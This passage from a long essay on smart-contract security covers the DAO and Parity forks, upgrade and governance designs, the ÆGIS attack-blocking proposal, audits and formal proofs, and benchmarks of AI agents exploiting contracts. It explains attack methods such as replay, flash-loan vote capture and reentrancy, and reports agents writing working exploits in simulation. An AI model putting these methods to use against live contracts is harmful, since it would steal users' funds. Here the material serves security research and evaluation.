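This created a new hazard for people who had never invested in The DAO. Both chains accepted the same signatures, which made what programmers call a replay attack possible. If Anna paid Ben 5 ether on the new chain, Ben could copy her signed transaction to the old chain and collect 5 units of its currency. Buterin advised anyone who wanted to use the old currency to first move it to a separate account through a special contract, and he encouraged the old chain's supporters to change its transaction format.

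### Why the Parity ether stayed frozen

Restoring the library that Parity's wallets had lost in November 2017 would also have required a hard fork. Shen reported that Buterin publicly declined to comment on the wallets.

Parity then published four variants of a proposal. In general, they would let the creator of a self-destructed contract publish new code at the old address. With that change, Parity could have put a working library back at the address the wallets used, and the owners could have withdrawn their ether.

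But the change would have applied to every other destroyed contract. Hacking Distributed gave the example of an exchange that has an employee publish its contract from a temporary address. The exchange later senses an attack, destroys the contract and moves its customers' money to safety. Some customers' programs keep sending funds to the old address. Under Parity's proposals, the employee could publish new code there and keep whatever arrived. One variant might have let a stranger do something similar.

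Until then, programmers could rely on code published at an address either staying the same or disappearing. Auditors had approved contracts on that basis and would have had to repeat some of their work. Hacking Distributed recommended keeping the two problems apart. Ethereum could improve its rules for future contracts, and an optional fork could restore particular contracts after a long public review. The post took no position on whether the owners should get their ether back.

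None of the four variants took effect. EIP-999, which would have restored only Parity's library, also failed, so worries about a general power to replace code can't be the whole explanation.

Recovery was technically no harder than it had been for The DAO. The ether was in known wallets, its owners were easy to identify, and no thief was about to move it. The lack of a thief may have counted against the owners, because refusing to fork in 2017 enriched nobody, while in 2016 it would have left a criminal with a fortune. It also meant there was no deadline, so the argument could go on indefinitely.

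Far more people also had something to lose in The DAO than in the frozen wallets. The DAO held about 15% of all ether, while the frozen wallets held less than 1%. More than half of the frozen ether belonged to Polkadot, which made the rescue look like a favour to Parity's own founder. By then people had also seen a hard fork split Ethereum in two.

These explanations are hard to separate with only two cases. The number of people who lost money seems to matter most, because a hard fork needs thousands of people to install new software, and they are more likely to do so when their own money is at stake. If so, whether a fault gets repaired this way depends more on how many people it hurts than on how severe it is.

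### Whether the code or its purpose governs

The day after the DAO theft, an open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online. The writer said they had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" by using a feature that rewarded people for splitting. Morris (2016) described the letter as "claiming to be from the attacker". According to CryptoCoinsNews, Buterin thought the signature looked wrong because it did not fit any standard encoding he knew of. The thief may not have written the letter, but the argument doesn't depend on who did.

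The letter relied on The DAO's published terms, which made the contract's code the whole agreement. Any description in ordinary language was "merely offered for educational purposes", and the code controlled if the two conflicted. The code had paid out the ether, so the writer argued that taking it back would be theft.

This argument has some force even for people who don't sympathise with the thief. Investors chose a contract over a fund manager so that nobody could change the rules later. If participants can overrule a contract when enough money is at stake, somebody still has discretion, and large or well-connected losers will find it easier to get help. Fortune reported that critics saw conflicts of interest in the rescue. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Todd objected to the pressure Ethereum's developers were putting on the community. He quoted a tweet in which Slock.it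 asked for the identity of anyone organising opposition to a fork.

Supporters of the fork could answer that splitting was obviously meant to let an investor leave with her own share, and that the code paid out other people's shares only by mistake. Also, if only the code counts, nothing distinguishes the thief from the friendly hackers, who ran the same exploit on the same contract. People condemned the thief but approved of the friendly hackers because of what each meant to do with the ether.

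The terms were also weaker than they looked. Hinkes (2021) points out in *The Limits of Code Deference* that investors could send ether to the contract without reading the terms or clicking a button to accept them. The DAO's promoters had also made contradictory statements about investors' legal position, some of which implied that agreements existed outside the code.

The principle that "the code governs" has a further difficulty, because The DAO's code ran on top of Ethereum's. Ethereum's participants had always been able to change the chain's rules by installing different software, and anyone who invested in The DAO accepted that risk too. On this view the fork broke no promise, but that doesn't show it was right, since the same reasoning would excuse confiscating an honest person's ether if most participants went along with it.

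Hinkes describes later funds that tried to settle in advance whether members would be bound by what the code did, using an ordinary legal agreement alongside it. Members of MetaCartel Ventures promise not to sue over what the fund's smart contracts do, as far as the law allows. But the agreement treats "exceptional" outcomes as errors, which go to an internal dispute procedure. The LAO, another fund, treats an action by its code as if a majority of members had approved it in writing.

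Before smart contracts, companies that ordered goods by automated computer messages signed paper agreements not to dispute a contract merely because machines had made it. Hinkes found little evidence that anyone had successfully challenged such a waiver in court. Those agreements settled only whether a contract existed, whereas a smart contract also transfers the property.

He concludes that no wording can rule out a lawsuit. Even then, a court may not be able to help the winner much, because it can give orders only to people, and they can't obey an order to change a contract if nobody has the power to change it.

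MetaCartel's approach seems the most useful of these. It lets the code's result stand in ordinary cases and establishes beforehand who will decide whether a result was a mistake. The DAO's investors had no such procedure, so thousands of strangers had to invent one in a month.

### Upgradeable contracts

An upgradeable contract has two parts. The "proxy" holds the money and records at an address that never changes, and a separate "logic contract" holds the code. The proxy forwards each request to the logic contract in a delegated call, as Parity's wallets did, but it keeps the logic contract's address in a record that somebody can change.

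Suppose Anna has 5 ether in an upgradeable savings contract, and its developers find a fault in the withdrawal function.

1. The proxy is using version 1 of the code.
2. The developers publish version 2 at a new address. Nothing changes for Anna yet.
3. An administrator sends the proxy a transaction that replaces version 1's address with version 2's.
4. Anna asks the same proxy for 2 ether. It runs version 2 on her recorded balance of 5 and pays her.

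Anna didn't have to move her money or even know about the fault. But she also couldn't refuse version 2. Whoever controls the upgrade can take everything the contract holds, so version 2 could just as easily have sent her 5 ether to the administrator.

Honest upgrades can also go wrong, because the proxy stores its records by numbered place, not by name. Say version 1 keeps the administrator's address in place 0 and the total of all deposits in place 1. The author of version 2 adds a fee rate at the top of the list, so version 2 looks for every other record one place too late. It reads the administrator's address as the fee rate and the total deposits as the administrator's address. A reviewer who reads only version 2 may find nothing wrong with it.

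### Pauses, delays and votes

Publishing corrected code takes time, so many contracts also have a pause, a stored flag that the important functions check before they do anything. One transaction sets the flag, and the contract then blocks withdrawals or trades. Designers can reasonably give this power to fewer people than the power to upgrade, since a pause cannot send money anywhere. A pause can still lock everybody out, as happened to Parity's customers, if the person who holds the key loses it or turns hostile. A pause that lapses after a few days limits this risk, although a real attack might outlast it.

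With a time delay, a change that the administrators approve waits in a public queue for a set period before it can take effect. Depositors can read the new code and withdraw their money if they dislike it, and the administrators can cancel a change they never meant to approve. The DAO's waiting periods gave its investors a similar chance to react.

Delays hold up good changes as well as bad ones. For example, an update might accidentally pay customers ten times the rewards they have earned, in a contract where every change takes seven days of notice and voting. Even if the developers found the mistake and wrote a correction within two hours, the contract would still overpay for a week, and anyone who read the public correction could learn how to claim the excess. A pause on rewards would stop the loss if the contract already included one.

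Some projects let their customers vote on changes, with one vote for each token. This avoids trusting a few administrators, but people can buy or borrow tokens. Blockchains offer flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay the loan within the same transaction. If they don't, the whole transaction reverts, including the loan.

Suppose a contract holds $100 million and lets holders of two-thirds of the voting tokens change its code immediately. In a single transaction, an attacker could take out a flash loan, obtain enough tokens, vote for an update that sends the $100 million to their own address, run the update and repay the loan. They would need only enough money for the fees, and the attack would work even though the contract counted the votes correctly. Counting only tokens that people held before the proposal appeared would prevent this. A delay between the vote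 and the change would also prevent it, since a flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction.

### Attacks through the administrators

Leaving the decision to named key holders prevents attacks with borrowed votes, but attackers can target the key holders instead. Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million this way in April 2026. The attackers deceived the signers of its multisig into approving administrative transactions whose effects the signers didn't understand, then took the money in about twelve minutes.

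The approvals also did not expire. A signed transaction on Solana normally lapses within a minute or two, but users can prepare one that stays valid until somebody submits it. This helps when signers live in different time zones. It also lets an attacker trick people into signing a transaction and submit it later, when they have forgotten about it.

Twelve minutes is too short for a group of people to notice a theft, agree on what is happening and respond. They would need a chance to step in earlier, after a change is approved but before it takes effect. Requiring more signatures would have helped only if an extra signer had understood what the transaction did. Signers therefore need to see what an administrative change will do, in terms they can check. An expiry date on each approval would limit how long a mistaken signature stayed dangerous.

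Administrators can cause serious harm without deception. Nomad's faulty update made its bridge accept every unproved message, and the owner of KelpDAO's bridge had cut the number of required verifiers from two to one.

Changes to Ethereum itself carry the same risk on a larger scale. In January 2019 its developers were about to release an upgrade called Constantinople, which lowered the gas cost of certain operations. Many programmers had relied on the 2,300-gas limit on ordinary payments to protect their contracts, but after the upgrade that much gas would have been enough to alter stored records. Just before the release, researchers realised that this would open some previously secure contracts to reentrancy, even though their code had not changed, and the developers postponed the upgrade.

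### Blocking known attacks by vote

*ÆGIS* (Ferreira Torres, Fiz Pontiveros and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to protect faulty contracts without replacing their code. Every Ethereum node would watch each transaction as it ran and revert any that matched a known kind of attack. The fault would remain in the contract, but thieves could exploit it only in ways the system did not recognise.

Each "attack pattern" is a short description in a special-purpose language. The pattern for the simplest kind of reentrancy has two conditions. First, a contract must make a call and, before that call finishes, make the same call to the same address from the same point in its code. Second, the inner and outer runs must then both write to the same record. An ordinary withdrawal calls the customer once and updates her balance once, so it doesn't match.

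Detecting the Parity theft of July 2017 requires a more complicated pattern because the attacker used two transactions, one to name a new owner and one to withdraw the money. ÆGIS therefore follows data from one transaction to the next. It looks for a delegated call that writes a caller's input to a stored record, followed by a payment that depends on that record.

The patterns would live in a smart contract, where every node could read the same list. Anyone could propose an addition or a removal. Voters would submit a hash of their vote with a deposit, then reveal the vote during a later period to get the deposit back. The hash would keep votes secret until voting closed, so nobody could wait to see how others voted. A pattern would take effect once more than half the voters had revealed a yes.

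Choosing the voters is harder. Ferreira Torres and colleagues doubt that miners are suitable, because miners benefit from simple patterns that run quickly, even if slower ones would detect more attacks. They suggest a panel of security experts whom a group of administrators can appoint and remove, but admit that this brings back the trusted third parties Ethereum was supposed to avoid. As an alternative, they suggest giving a vote to anyone who deposits a fixed amount of ether, but a rich attacker could then buy a majority.

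To test ÆGIS, its developers replayed almost 5 million past transactions involving 675,444 contracts. ÆGIS flagged 1,118 transactions as attacks on 248 contracts, 236 of which were affected by the second Parity incident. The developers checked the flagged contracts by hand and found no false alarms. An earlier tool, Sereum, had reported 16 contracts as victims of reentrancy, but only 2 were genuine. Of those 16, ÆGIS flagged only the 2 genuine victims.

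These results are encouraging about false alarms, each of which would block an honest customer. They are weaker evidence about missed attacks, because the researchers checked the transactions ÆGIS had flagged but not the millions it had passed. The researchers also wrote the patterns after studying The DAO and Parity. A thief with a new method would succeed until someone wrote a pattern for it and the voters approved it.

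ÆGIS avoids the flaw in the 2016 soft fork. The sender of a blocked transaction still pays for its gas, so nobody could make miners work for free. But charging for blocked transactions means changing Ethereum's rules, and installing ÆGIS would take a hard fork. After that, the voters could add patterns without another fork. Nodes would also have to analyze each transaction, which took 108 milliseconds on average in the test, though half took 24 or less.

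Ferreira Torres and colleagues acknowledge that a proposed pattern is public while it is being voted on, so a thief could read it, search for contracts with that fault and rob them before the vote finishes. Encrypting the proposals would prevent this, but the contract could no longer count the votes automatically. An overly broad pattern could also freeze honest customers' money across thousands of contracts at once, and a hostile majority could approve one on purpose.

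### Repair routes compared

| Route | Speed | Who must agree | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly hackers drain the contract first | Days for The DAO | Nobody | Owners must trust the rescuers to return the money |
| Soft fork | Planned for 13 days after the DAO theft, then abandoned | Most miners | Attackers can make miners work without pay; honest users may be frozen too |
| Hard fork | 33 days for The DAO | Nearly everyone who runs a node | The chain may split, and signed payments may work on both sides |
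| Upgrade by key holders, no delay | Minutes once the code is ready | The required number of signers | Thieves who deceive the signers or steal their keys can take everything |
| Upgrade by token vote, no delay | As soon as the vote passes | Holders of enough tokens | Attackers can borrow the votes |
| Upgrade with a time delay | Days | Signers or voters, with time for others to object or leave | A known fault stays open during the wait |
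| Pause | One transaction | Often one person or a small group | Owners can't withdraw, and stolen money doesn't come back |
| ÆGIS | Two voting periods, after a hard fork to install it | More than half of the chosen voters | Proposals reveal faults to thieves; a bad pattern blocks honest users |

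## Finding flaws: audits, proofs and AI agents

Every way of repairing a deployed contract has drawbacks, and some contracts can't be repaired at all. Developers therefore try to find faults before they publish the code. They hire auditors, offer bounties, run automated analysers and occasionally prove mathematically that the code does what they intended. More recently, both developers and thieves have been able to use AI agents to look for faults.

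### Four ways to check a contract

Suppose a savings contract has two faults. It pays customers before lowering their balances, as The DAO did, and it adds 5% interest every month when its developers meant 5% a year. Paying before updating balances is dangerous in almost any contract, but adding 5% a month is wrong only because the developers intended a different rate.

In an audit, people read the code and compare it with what the developers say it should do. Some projects hire a security firm, and others hold contests on sites such as Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find faults within a fixed period. A good auditor could catch both faults in the savings contract, since she can ask the developers what interest rate they meant. But an audit covers only the version and files that the client submits, which may be why three firms missed the faulty overflow check at Cetus. Auditors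 can also notice a fault without realising how serious it is, as happened with Balancer's rounding.

A bug bounty is a reward for anyone who reports a fault privately instead of exploiting it. Bounties usually run after launch, so they cover the code as people use it, including its connections to other contracts. They can also attract far more people than an audit. But if nobody reports anything, the developers can't tell whether the code is sound or nobody looked. Someone who could steal $50 million also may not settle for a $1 million reward. If the code can't be changed, even an honest report may only give the developers time to warn their customers.

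An automated analyser is a program that searches for faults. There are several kinds:

- A static analyser reads the code without running it and looks for suspicious patterns, such as a payment that comes before an update to the records.
- A fuzzer runs the contract thousands of times with different inputs and watches for a bad result.
- A symbolic execution tool treats the inputs as unknowns, like x in algebra, and looks for values that would produce a bad result.

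All of these methods need a definition of a bad result. A toolmaker can build in a warning about early payments, because it applies to nearly every contract. No tool comes with a rule against 5% monthly interest, so the contract's developers would have to think of that rule and add it themselves.

A formal proof shows that the code meets a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the code should do. The proof covers every possible input, whereas a fuzzer might try a million different deposits. But the specification itself can be wrong. If its author copied the monthly rate from the code, the proof would succeed and the contract would still pay too much.

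### What automated analysers have caught

In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) tested five analysers, all of which run without user input, on the contracts involved in 127 real attacks. They chose the five from 75 candidates, partly for their popularity and partly to cover different techniques.

| | Attacks | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks in the study | 127 | $2,332 million |
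| Attacks of a type that at least one tool looks for | 32 | $272 million |
| Attacks that the tools could have prevented | 11 | $149 million |

The tools could therefore have prevented 11 of the 127 attacks (about 9%) and about 6% of the losses. Those 11 were among the 13 attacks that involved reentrancy, the flaw exploited in The DAO, and the tools missed every attack that didn't involve it. None of the tools checked for the two most common causes, which were missing logic or checks (42 attacks) and manipulation of a price that the contract read from its own blockchain (29). Four of them checked for integer overflow, which caused none of the attacks.

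Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that accept user guidance could have prevented up to 47 of the attacks. This result is much better, but it depends on the user writing the right rule.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* by classifying flaws instead of running tools on them. They studied 516 flaws from 2021 and 2022, most of them from Code4rena contests, and asked whether a general definition of a bad result, such as an overflow, would be enough to detect each one. According to the literature review *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks* (2024), they found that existing tools could not detect about 80% of exploitable flaws. *SmartInv* (2024) surveyed flaws for which projects had paid bounties and found that 81% of the exploitable ones were "functional", meaning they depended on what the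 particular contract was supposed to do.

Analysers also raise many false alarms. *Why Smart Contracts Reported as Vulnerable Were Not Exploited* describes a test of seven detectors on almost 137,000 contracts. The detectors flagged 4,364, and about three-quarters of those could not be exploited. Even contracts that researchers use as examples of vulnerable code are often safe in practice. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) reports successful attacks on only 91 of 143 such contracts. In most of the others, only the owner could reach the faulty code or the fault did no harm.

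People have to review all these warnings. Chaliasos and colleagues also surveyed 49 developers and auditors, and 76% of the auditors said they spent no more than a fifth of an audit using tools. Just over half found the tools helpful, while 38% did not.

Newer analysers cover more kinds of flaw. *Capturing Monetarily Exploitable Vulnerability in Smart Contracts via Auditor Knowledge-Learning Fuzzing* (2026) presents a fuzzer that uses auditors' knowledge to look for flaws that could lose money. It reported 220 previously unknown flaws in more than 15,000 contracts, while the best competing tool reported 40. But the contracts' owners had confirmed only 12 of the 220 when the researchers submitted the paper, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

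### The proof of Ethereum's deposit contract

The strongest case for formal proof is Ethereum's deposit contract. In 2020 Ethereum was preparing to replace its miners with validators, who lock up ether as a stake and can lose some of it if they cheat. The contract takes these deposits and records them. Nobody would be able to correct it after launch, and an error could have lost people's deposits or kept new validators out.

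The contract summarises all deposits in a single Merkle root, the kind of fingerprint that bridges use to check transactions. Its tree has room for 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) deposits. Recalculating the whole tree for each new deposit would take billions of hashes, so the contract uses a shortcut.

For example, suppose a smaller tree has eight places and the first four are full. The contract has already saved the combined hash of those four. When the fifth deposit arrives, the contract updates the root in three steps:

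1. It hashes deposit 5 together with the empty place 6.
2. It combines the result with the standard hash for two empty places, 7 and 8.
3. It combines that result with the saved hash for places 1 to 4.

Recalculating the whole tree would take seven hashes. In the real tree, the shortcut takes 32 hashes instead of more than four billion. The source code is about 100 lines long, but it is hard to tell from reading the code that the shortcut always gives the right answer.

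Runtime Verification's *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* describes how the verifiers first showed that the shortcut gives the same root as recalculating the whole tree. They then showed that the compiled bytecode, about 3,000 instructions, carries out the method correctly, so they didn't have to trust the compiler. The work took about seven person-weeks, and the bytecode specification ran to about 1,000 lines, ten times as long as the source code.

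They found several faults along the way:

- If all the places in the tree were full, the contract gave the root of an empty tree. The verifiers had read the code and thought it was correct, and noticed the fault only when they couldn't complete the proof. Nobody could have triggered it in practice, since each deposit must be at least 1 ether and there are far fewer than 4.3 billion ether.
- The contract accepted some requests that were too short to contain a valid deposit. It would have recorded meaningless data, and the depositor would have lost the ether.
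- The function that reports the number of deposits returned a stray byte, which could have misled other contracts. This came from a fault in the compiler, so nobody could have found it by reading the source.
- Another compiler fault fixed the amount of gas that the contract passed to some of Ethereum's built-in functions. If a later hard fork had raised the price of those functions, every deposit would have failed.

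The developers corrected all of these. The verifiers nearly missed the gas fault because their specification at first covered only Ethereum's current fees. Late in the project, the developers went through the specification with them, and the verifiers realised that the contract also had to work after future fee changes. Without that conversation, they could have completed a proof that was valid under their specification, even though the contract might one day stop accepting deposits.

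A computer had checked the proof about the bytecode, but part of the argument for the shortcut was still on paper. In *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny*, Cassez (2021) presents what he believes was the first fully machine-checked proof of the shortcut. He finished it in October 2020, a month before the contract went live. His proof doesn't cover the bytecode, and he notes that the earlier proof relied on a specification written by hand that no computer had checked.

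The developers had also switched the contract's programming language from Vyper to Solidity, so the verifiers had to repeat the bytecode proof. They had verified the new version by June 2020, according to *Deposit Contract*, the notes that accompany the code.

The contract has no function for paying ether out, so its balance can only grow. This makes it important but also unusually easy to protect, because a thief can't withdraw anything. It is also short and doesn't run strangers' code. An exchange such as Balancer, by contrast, has to calculate prices and pay people, and its specification would have to define a fair price after hundreds of trades in a row.

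The proof also covers only single transactions on the chain, so it can't stop a fake website from sending depositors to the wrong address. This kind of limit mattered a great deal at KelpDAO, where the contract itself worked correctly.

Researchers are still working to reduce what such proofs assume. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, published in October 2026, deals with exact gas costs, which caused one of the faults in the deposit contract.

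### SCONE-bench: AI agents as thieves

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Unlike an ordinary analyser, it can read a contract's comments and documentation and guess what the developers meant, so it may find faults that have no general definition.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working on a project with the AI company Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a test for AI agents. It contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025, excluding thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. For each contract, the agents got the source code and a private copy of the blockchain from the time of the attack. They never used a live blockchain. They had an hour per contract to write a program that would make a profit of at least 0.1 ether (or 0.1 BNB on Binance's chain).

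Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550 million in simulated funds. The training data for some of the models probably included accounts of these thefts, so Xiao and colleagues also looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these and took up to $4.6 million.

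The researchers say that the amount stolen from recent contracts in simulation doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. That trend depends heavily on two contracts, which account for 92% of the money. The share of contracts exploited is less sensitive to a few large thefts, and it also rose, from 2% to 56% in a year.

They then tried two of the models on 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. These were all tokens on Binance's chain with at least $1,000 available for trading. Both models found the same number of new flaws, two, worth $3,694 in total:

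- One contract had a function for estimating rewards that should only have reported a number. Its developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only, and each use of it gave the caller extra tokens.
- Another contract let people launch tokens and collected fees for them. If the creator of a token had not named anyone to receive the fees, the contract let any caller claim them.

Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so the profit would have been only about $200. But the researchers had barely filtered the contracts, and a thief could save money by skipping unpromising ones. Attacks were also getting cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70%.

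Xiao and colleagues also checked whether more complex contracts lost more money. They measured code length, the number of functions, the depth of nested conditions and several other features in 48 contracts exploited since the start of 2025. None of these correlated meaningfully with the amount stolen (coefficients ranged from −0.02 to −0.10). The loss seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held.

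Complexity could still make exploitable flaws more likely, which matters more when choosing a rule language. The comparison can't show whether it does, because every contract in the sample had such a flaw. It does suggest that a simple contract with a flaw can lose as much as a complex one.

### EVMbench and its critics

OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the auditing firm OtterSec released a broader test, EVMbench, in February 2026. It tests whether agents can find 120 flaws from 40 Code4rena contests, correct them and exploit a selection of them. The best agent found 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of the selection. EVMbench's developers concluded that finding a flaw was harder than exploiting or correcting it.

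Peng and colleagues disputed this the following month. About 36 of the 40 contests took place before August 2025, so the published answers may have been in the models' training data. Peng and colleagues therefore collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, when all the models they tested had finished training. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22 contracts, all 110 attempts failed, even with six hours per attempt.

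The agents did well on familiar flaws. All or nearly all of them spotted six of the 22, including an unchecked multiplication. No agent spotted four others, one of which involved a race to initialise a contract, the step that Parity had skipped with its library. These harder cases usually depended on how several contracts worked together. In one EVMbench task, the strongest agent described the faulty code as secure.

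Neither test penalised false alarms, so an agent could score well by reporting everything that looked suspicious. Peng and colleagues conclude that agents are useful for a first check but can't replace human auditors. Two of the three authors have ties to BlockSec, which sells audits. Their results also suggest that a thief could expect only limited help from the same agents.

### CyberChainBench: finding, exploiting and patching

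*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in June, is the largest of these tests. It covers 541 real attacks on nine blockchains. Agents worked from the contracts as deployed, and in about a fifth of cases they had only bytecode because nobody had published the source.

| Test | Cases | Best result for finding flaws | Best result for exploiting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench | 34 attacks after the models' training data ended | Not tested separately | 19 contracts, by three models combined |
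| EVMbench | 120 flaws from audit contests | 45.6% | 72.2% of a selection |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 thefts since mid-February 2026 | 65% | None |
| CyberChainBench | 541 past attacks, 200 of them for exploits | 37.5% | 43.7% of the real thief's profit, on average |

The results for exploits differ so much partly because the tests gave the agents different amounts of help. CyberChainBench gave them the faulty function and the type of fault. SCONE-bench's agents had to find the flaw themselves, but they had eight attempts and a million ether or BNB. Peng and colleagues gave no hints, and the agents had to obtain the tokens they needed for each attack. The failure of all 110 attempts therefore doesn't mean that agents can't exploit unfamiliar contracts, especially as SCONE-bench's agents found two new flaws in live contracts and wrote working exploits for them.

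Huang and colleagues also compared older attacks with 86 from 2025 onwards, which they say no model could have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.3% of the older flaws but 20.9% of the recent ones. Its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Having seen an attack in training therefore seems to help a model more with finding the flaw than with exploiting it. But models may have seen some of the recent attacks too, because Xiao and colleagues put the end of the training data for earlier models at March or June 2025, and newer models usually have more recent data.

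The agents did worst at patching. Huang and colleagues could test this for only 94 contracts, because they needed replaceable code, published source and a record of honest transactions. A patch passed if it blocked the original attack and still allowed the honest transactions. The best agent passed in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its patches also allowed the honest transactions. Most of them locked out honest users, much like the failure that froze Parity's wallets.

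This result is much worse than EVMbench's, where GPT-5.2 correctly patched about 90% of the flaws once it knew which mechanism was broken. CyberChainBench's agents knew the type of fault and the function, and could also study the attack. The difference may arise because CyberChainBench tests each patch against real customers' transactions, which can depend on details that a project's own tests don't cover.

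The newest models tested in CyberChainBench were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Developers have since released stronger ones, so these scores are better read as a minimum for current agents.

### Evidence of real thefts with AI

Simulations show that agents can carry out some thefts, but there is much less evidence about whether thieves are using them. After the Truebit theft, observers speculated that somebody had used AI to search forgotten contracts, but nobody has proved it. Four days after SCONE-bench's agents found the unclaimed fees in the token-launching contract, a real attacker took about $1,000 through the same flaw. Xiao and colleagues say the attacker found the flaw independently, but they don't say how. A skilled person could have found either flaw without AI.

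A blockchain records what a thief's transactions did, but not who or what wrote them. Stronger evidence of who or what did would have to come from a source such as a confession, a seized computer or an AI company's records of how a customer used its model.

### Better tools and old code

Agents help developers most before they publish a contract. Developers can then correct a fault without moving anyone's money, and thieves may not have seen the code yet. Developers can also tell the agent what they meant the contract to do. In EVMbench, hints about the broken mechanism raised GPT-5.2's exploit score from 62.5% to 76.4%. Developers wouldn't know in advance which mechanism was broken, but they could explain which results would be wrong. They can also ask an agent to demonstrate each suspected flaw on a private copy of the chain, which would rule out many false alarms.

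After publication, the advantage shifts to thieves. Developers who publish unalterable code in 2026 can check it beforehand only with 2026 tools, while thieves can keep attacking it with newer tools for as long as the contract holds money. The developers can keep checking too, but they may not be able to act on what they find. Only 153 of CyberChainBench's 541 cases involved contracts with replaceable code. In the rest, the developers would have had to pause the contract, if it could be paused, or get the money out before a thief did.

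Even that requires someone to be paying attention. Xiao and colleagues tried to report the two flaws they had found in live contracts. The developers of one contract did not reply, and a friendly hacker rescued the money. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other contract, which was the one the thief exploited.

The same tool is also worth more to a thief who will rob any contract than to a developer protecting one. Suppose an agent finds 40% of flaws. A developer who checks one faulty contract has a 60% chance of missing the problem. A thief who checks 1,000 contracts, ten of them faulty, can expect to find about four flaws. At $1.22 a contract, the search would cost $1,220, and a single lucrative flaw could bring in many times that amount.

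Checking the code repeatedly with different agents would improve the developer's chances of finding flaws, though some flaws seem too hard for any of the agents to find. A formal proof would keep its value as agents improved, because no agent can find an input that breaks a property the code has for every input. A better agent could still find a flaw in something the specification left out.

An AI chip could stay in use for years, so any firmware its makers could not change would be exposed to each new generation of AI agents. The makers would have to find its flaws before building the chip, while updatable policies would at least let them respond to flaws found later.

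## How far expressiveness explains the losses

A less expressive language would not have helped in some of the largest thefts, because the contracts had no faults. After The DAO, many people would still conclude that such a language is safer, because programmers can't misuse a power it doesn't give them and reviewers have less to check.

### The cases side by side

A narrower language omits some abilities, such as running a stranger's code or erasing a program. Safer defaults could have prevented some faults without removing any abilities. Solidity 0.8.0 can express the same rules as earlier versions, but its automatic overflow checks would have stopped the BeautyChain and Truebit thefts.

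| Case | Fault | Would a narrower language have excluded it? | Was a fault outside the contract enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, Lendf.me, GMX | Strangers' code ran before the records were complete | Yes, if transfers could not run it | No |
| Parity, July 2017 | Anyone could rerun the set-up function | No | No |
| Parity, November 2017 | A library with no owner could erase itself | Yes, if code could not be erased | Partly: Parity skipped a set-up step |
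| BeautyChain, SmartMesh, Truebit | Unchecked arithmetic | No, but automatic checks would have caught it | No |
| Cetus | Wrong threshold in an overflow check | No, but automatic checks on shifts would have caught it | No |
| Balancer | Rounding in the customer's favour | No | No |
| Bitcoin, 2010 | Unchecked total | No, since the fault was in fixed code | Yes, in the nodes' own software |
| Wormhole | Accepted a fake record of a signature check | No | No |
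| Nomad | Trusted the value zero, which is also how an empty record reads | No, but an error on reading empty records would have caught it | No |
| Verus, May 2026 | Never compared payouts with deposits | No | No |
| Ronin | Thieves held five of nine keys | No | Yes |
| KelpDAO | The only verifier received false data | No | Yes |
| Drift | Signers approved changes they didn't understand | No | Yes |

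A narrower language would most clearly have helped at The DAO, Lendf.me, GMX and Parity (November 2017). Those four cases cost roughly $265 million to $280 million at the prices of the time, while Ronin, KelpDAO and Drift cost about $1.2 billion. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the ratio between the two totals could be very different across all thefts.

The Parity freeze also shows that an optional restriction may not help. Parity could have used Solidity's restricted "library" construct but chose an ordinary contract.

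### The case for a narrower language

Reentrancy is the best argument for restricting a language, because it can't happen unless a contract runs someone else's code before finishing its own work. Suppose a language let a contract record that it owes Anna 2 ether but not send the money. The blockchain would make all recorded payments after the contract finished. By the time Anna's code ran, her balance would already be lower, and no programmer would have to remember the right order of steps.

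The DAO could have worked this way, since it only had to pay investors their shares. Buterin gives the example of an exchange that trades any token, which could not work this way because it may have to see the result of a transfer before it updates its records.

Calls between contracts also make other attacks cheaper. In April 2022 an attacker took $181 million from a project called Beanstalk after borrowing votes with a flash loan. If the attacker had not been able to borrow, vote and repay in a single transaction, they would have needed a large amount of money or collateral.

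Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, sorted 218 thefts by cause. They took place between January 2022 and March 2026 and cost $7.76 billion. Reentrancy accounts for 3.3% of the losses, and adding flash loans, price manipulation and attacks on voting brings the figure to about 18%. This is a generous estimate of the share due to expressiveness, because even a very simple lending contract can lose money if it trusts the wrong price.

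A flexible contract can also make a mistaken signature more costly. In February 2025 attackers took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft to date. According to Beyer, they tricked the signers of Bybit's multisig wallet into approving a disguised upgrade to its contract. A wallet without an upgrade function could not have carried out that instruction, though the attackers might have disguised an ordinary payment instead.

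Expressive code causes more trouble than thefts show, because auditors find many faults before thieves do. Beyer, who works for an auditing firm, also collected 23,818 published audit findings from 22 firms. Of these, 491 concerned reentrancy and 1,278 concerned overflow and other arithmetic faults. A language that ruled out these faults would have saved auditors the work of finding them and developers the work of correcting them.

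### Simple rules that failed

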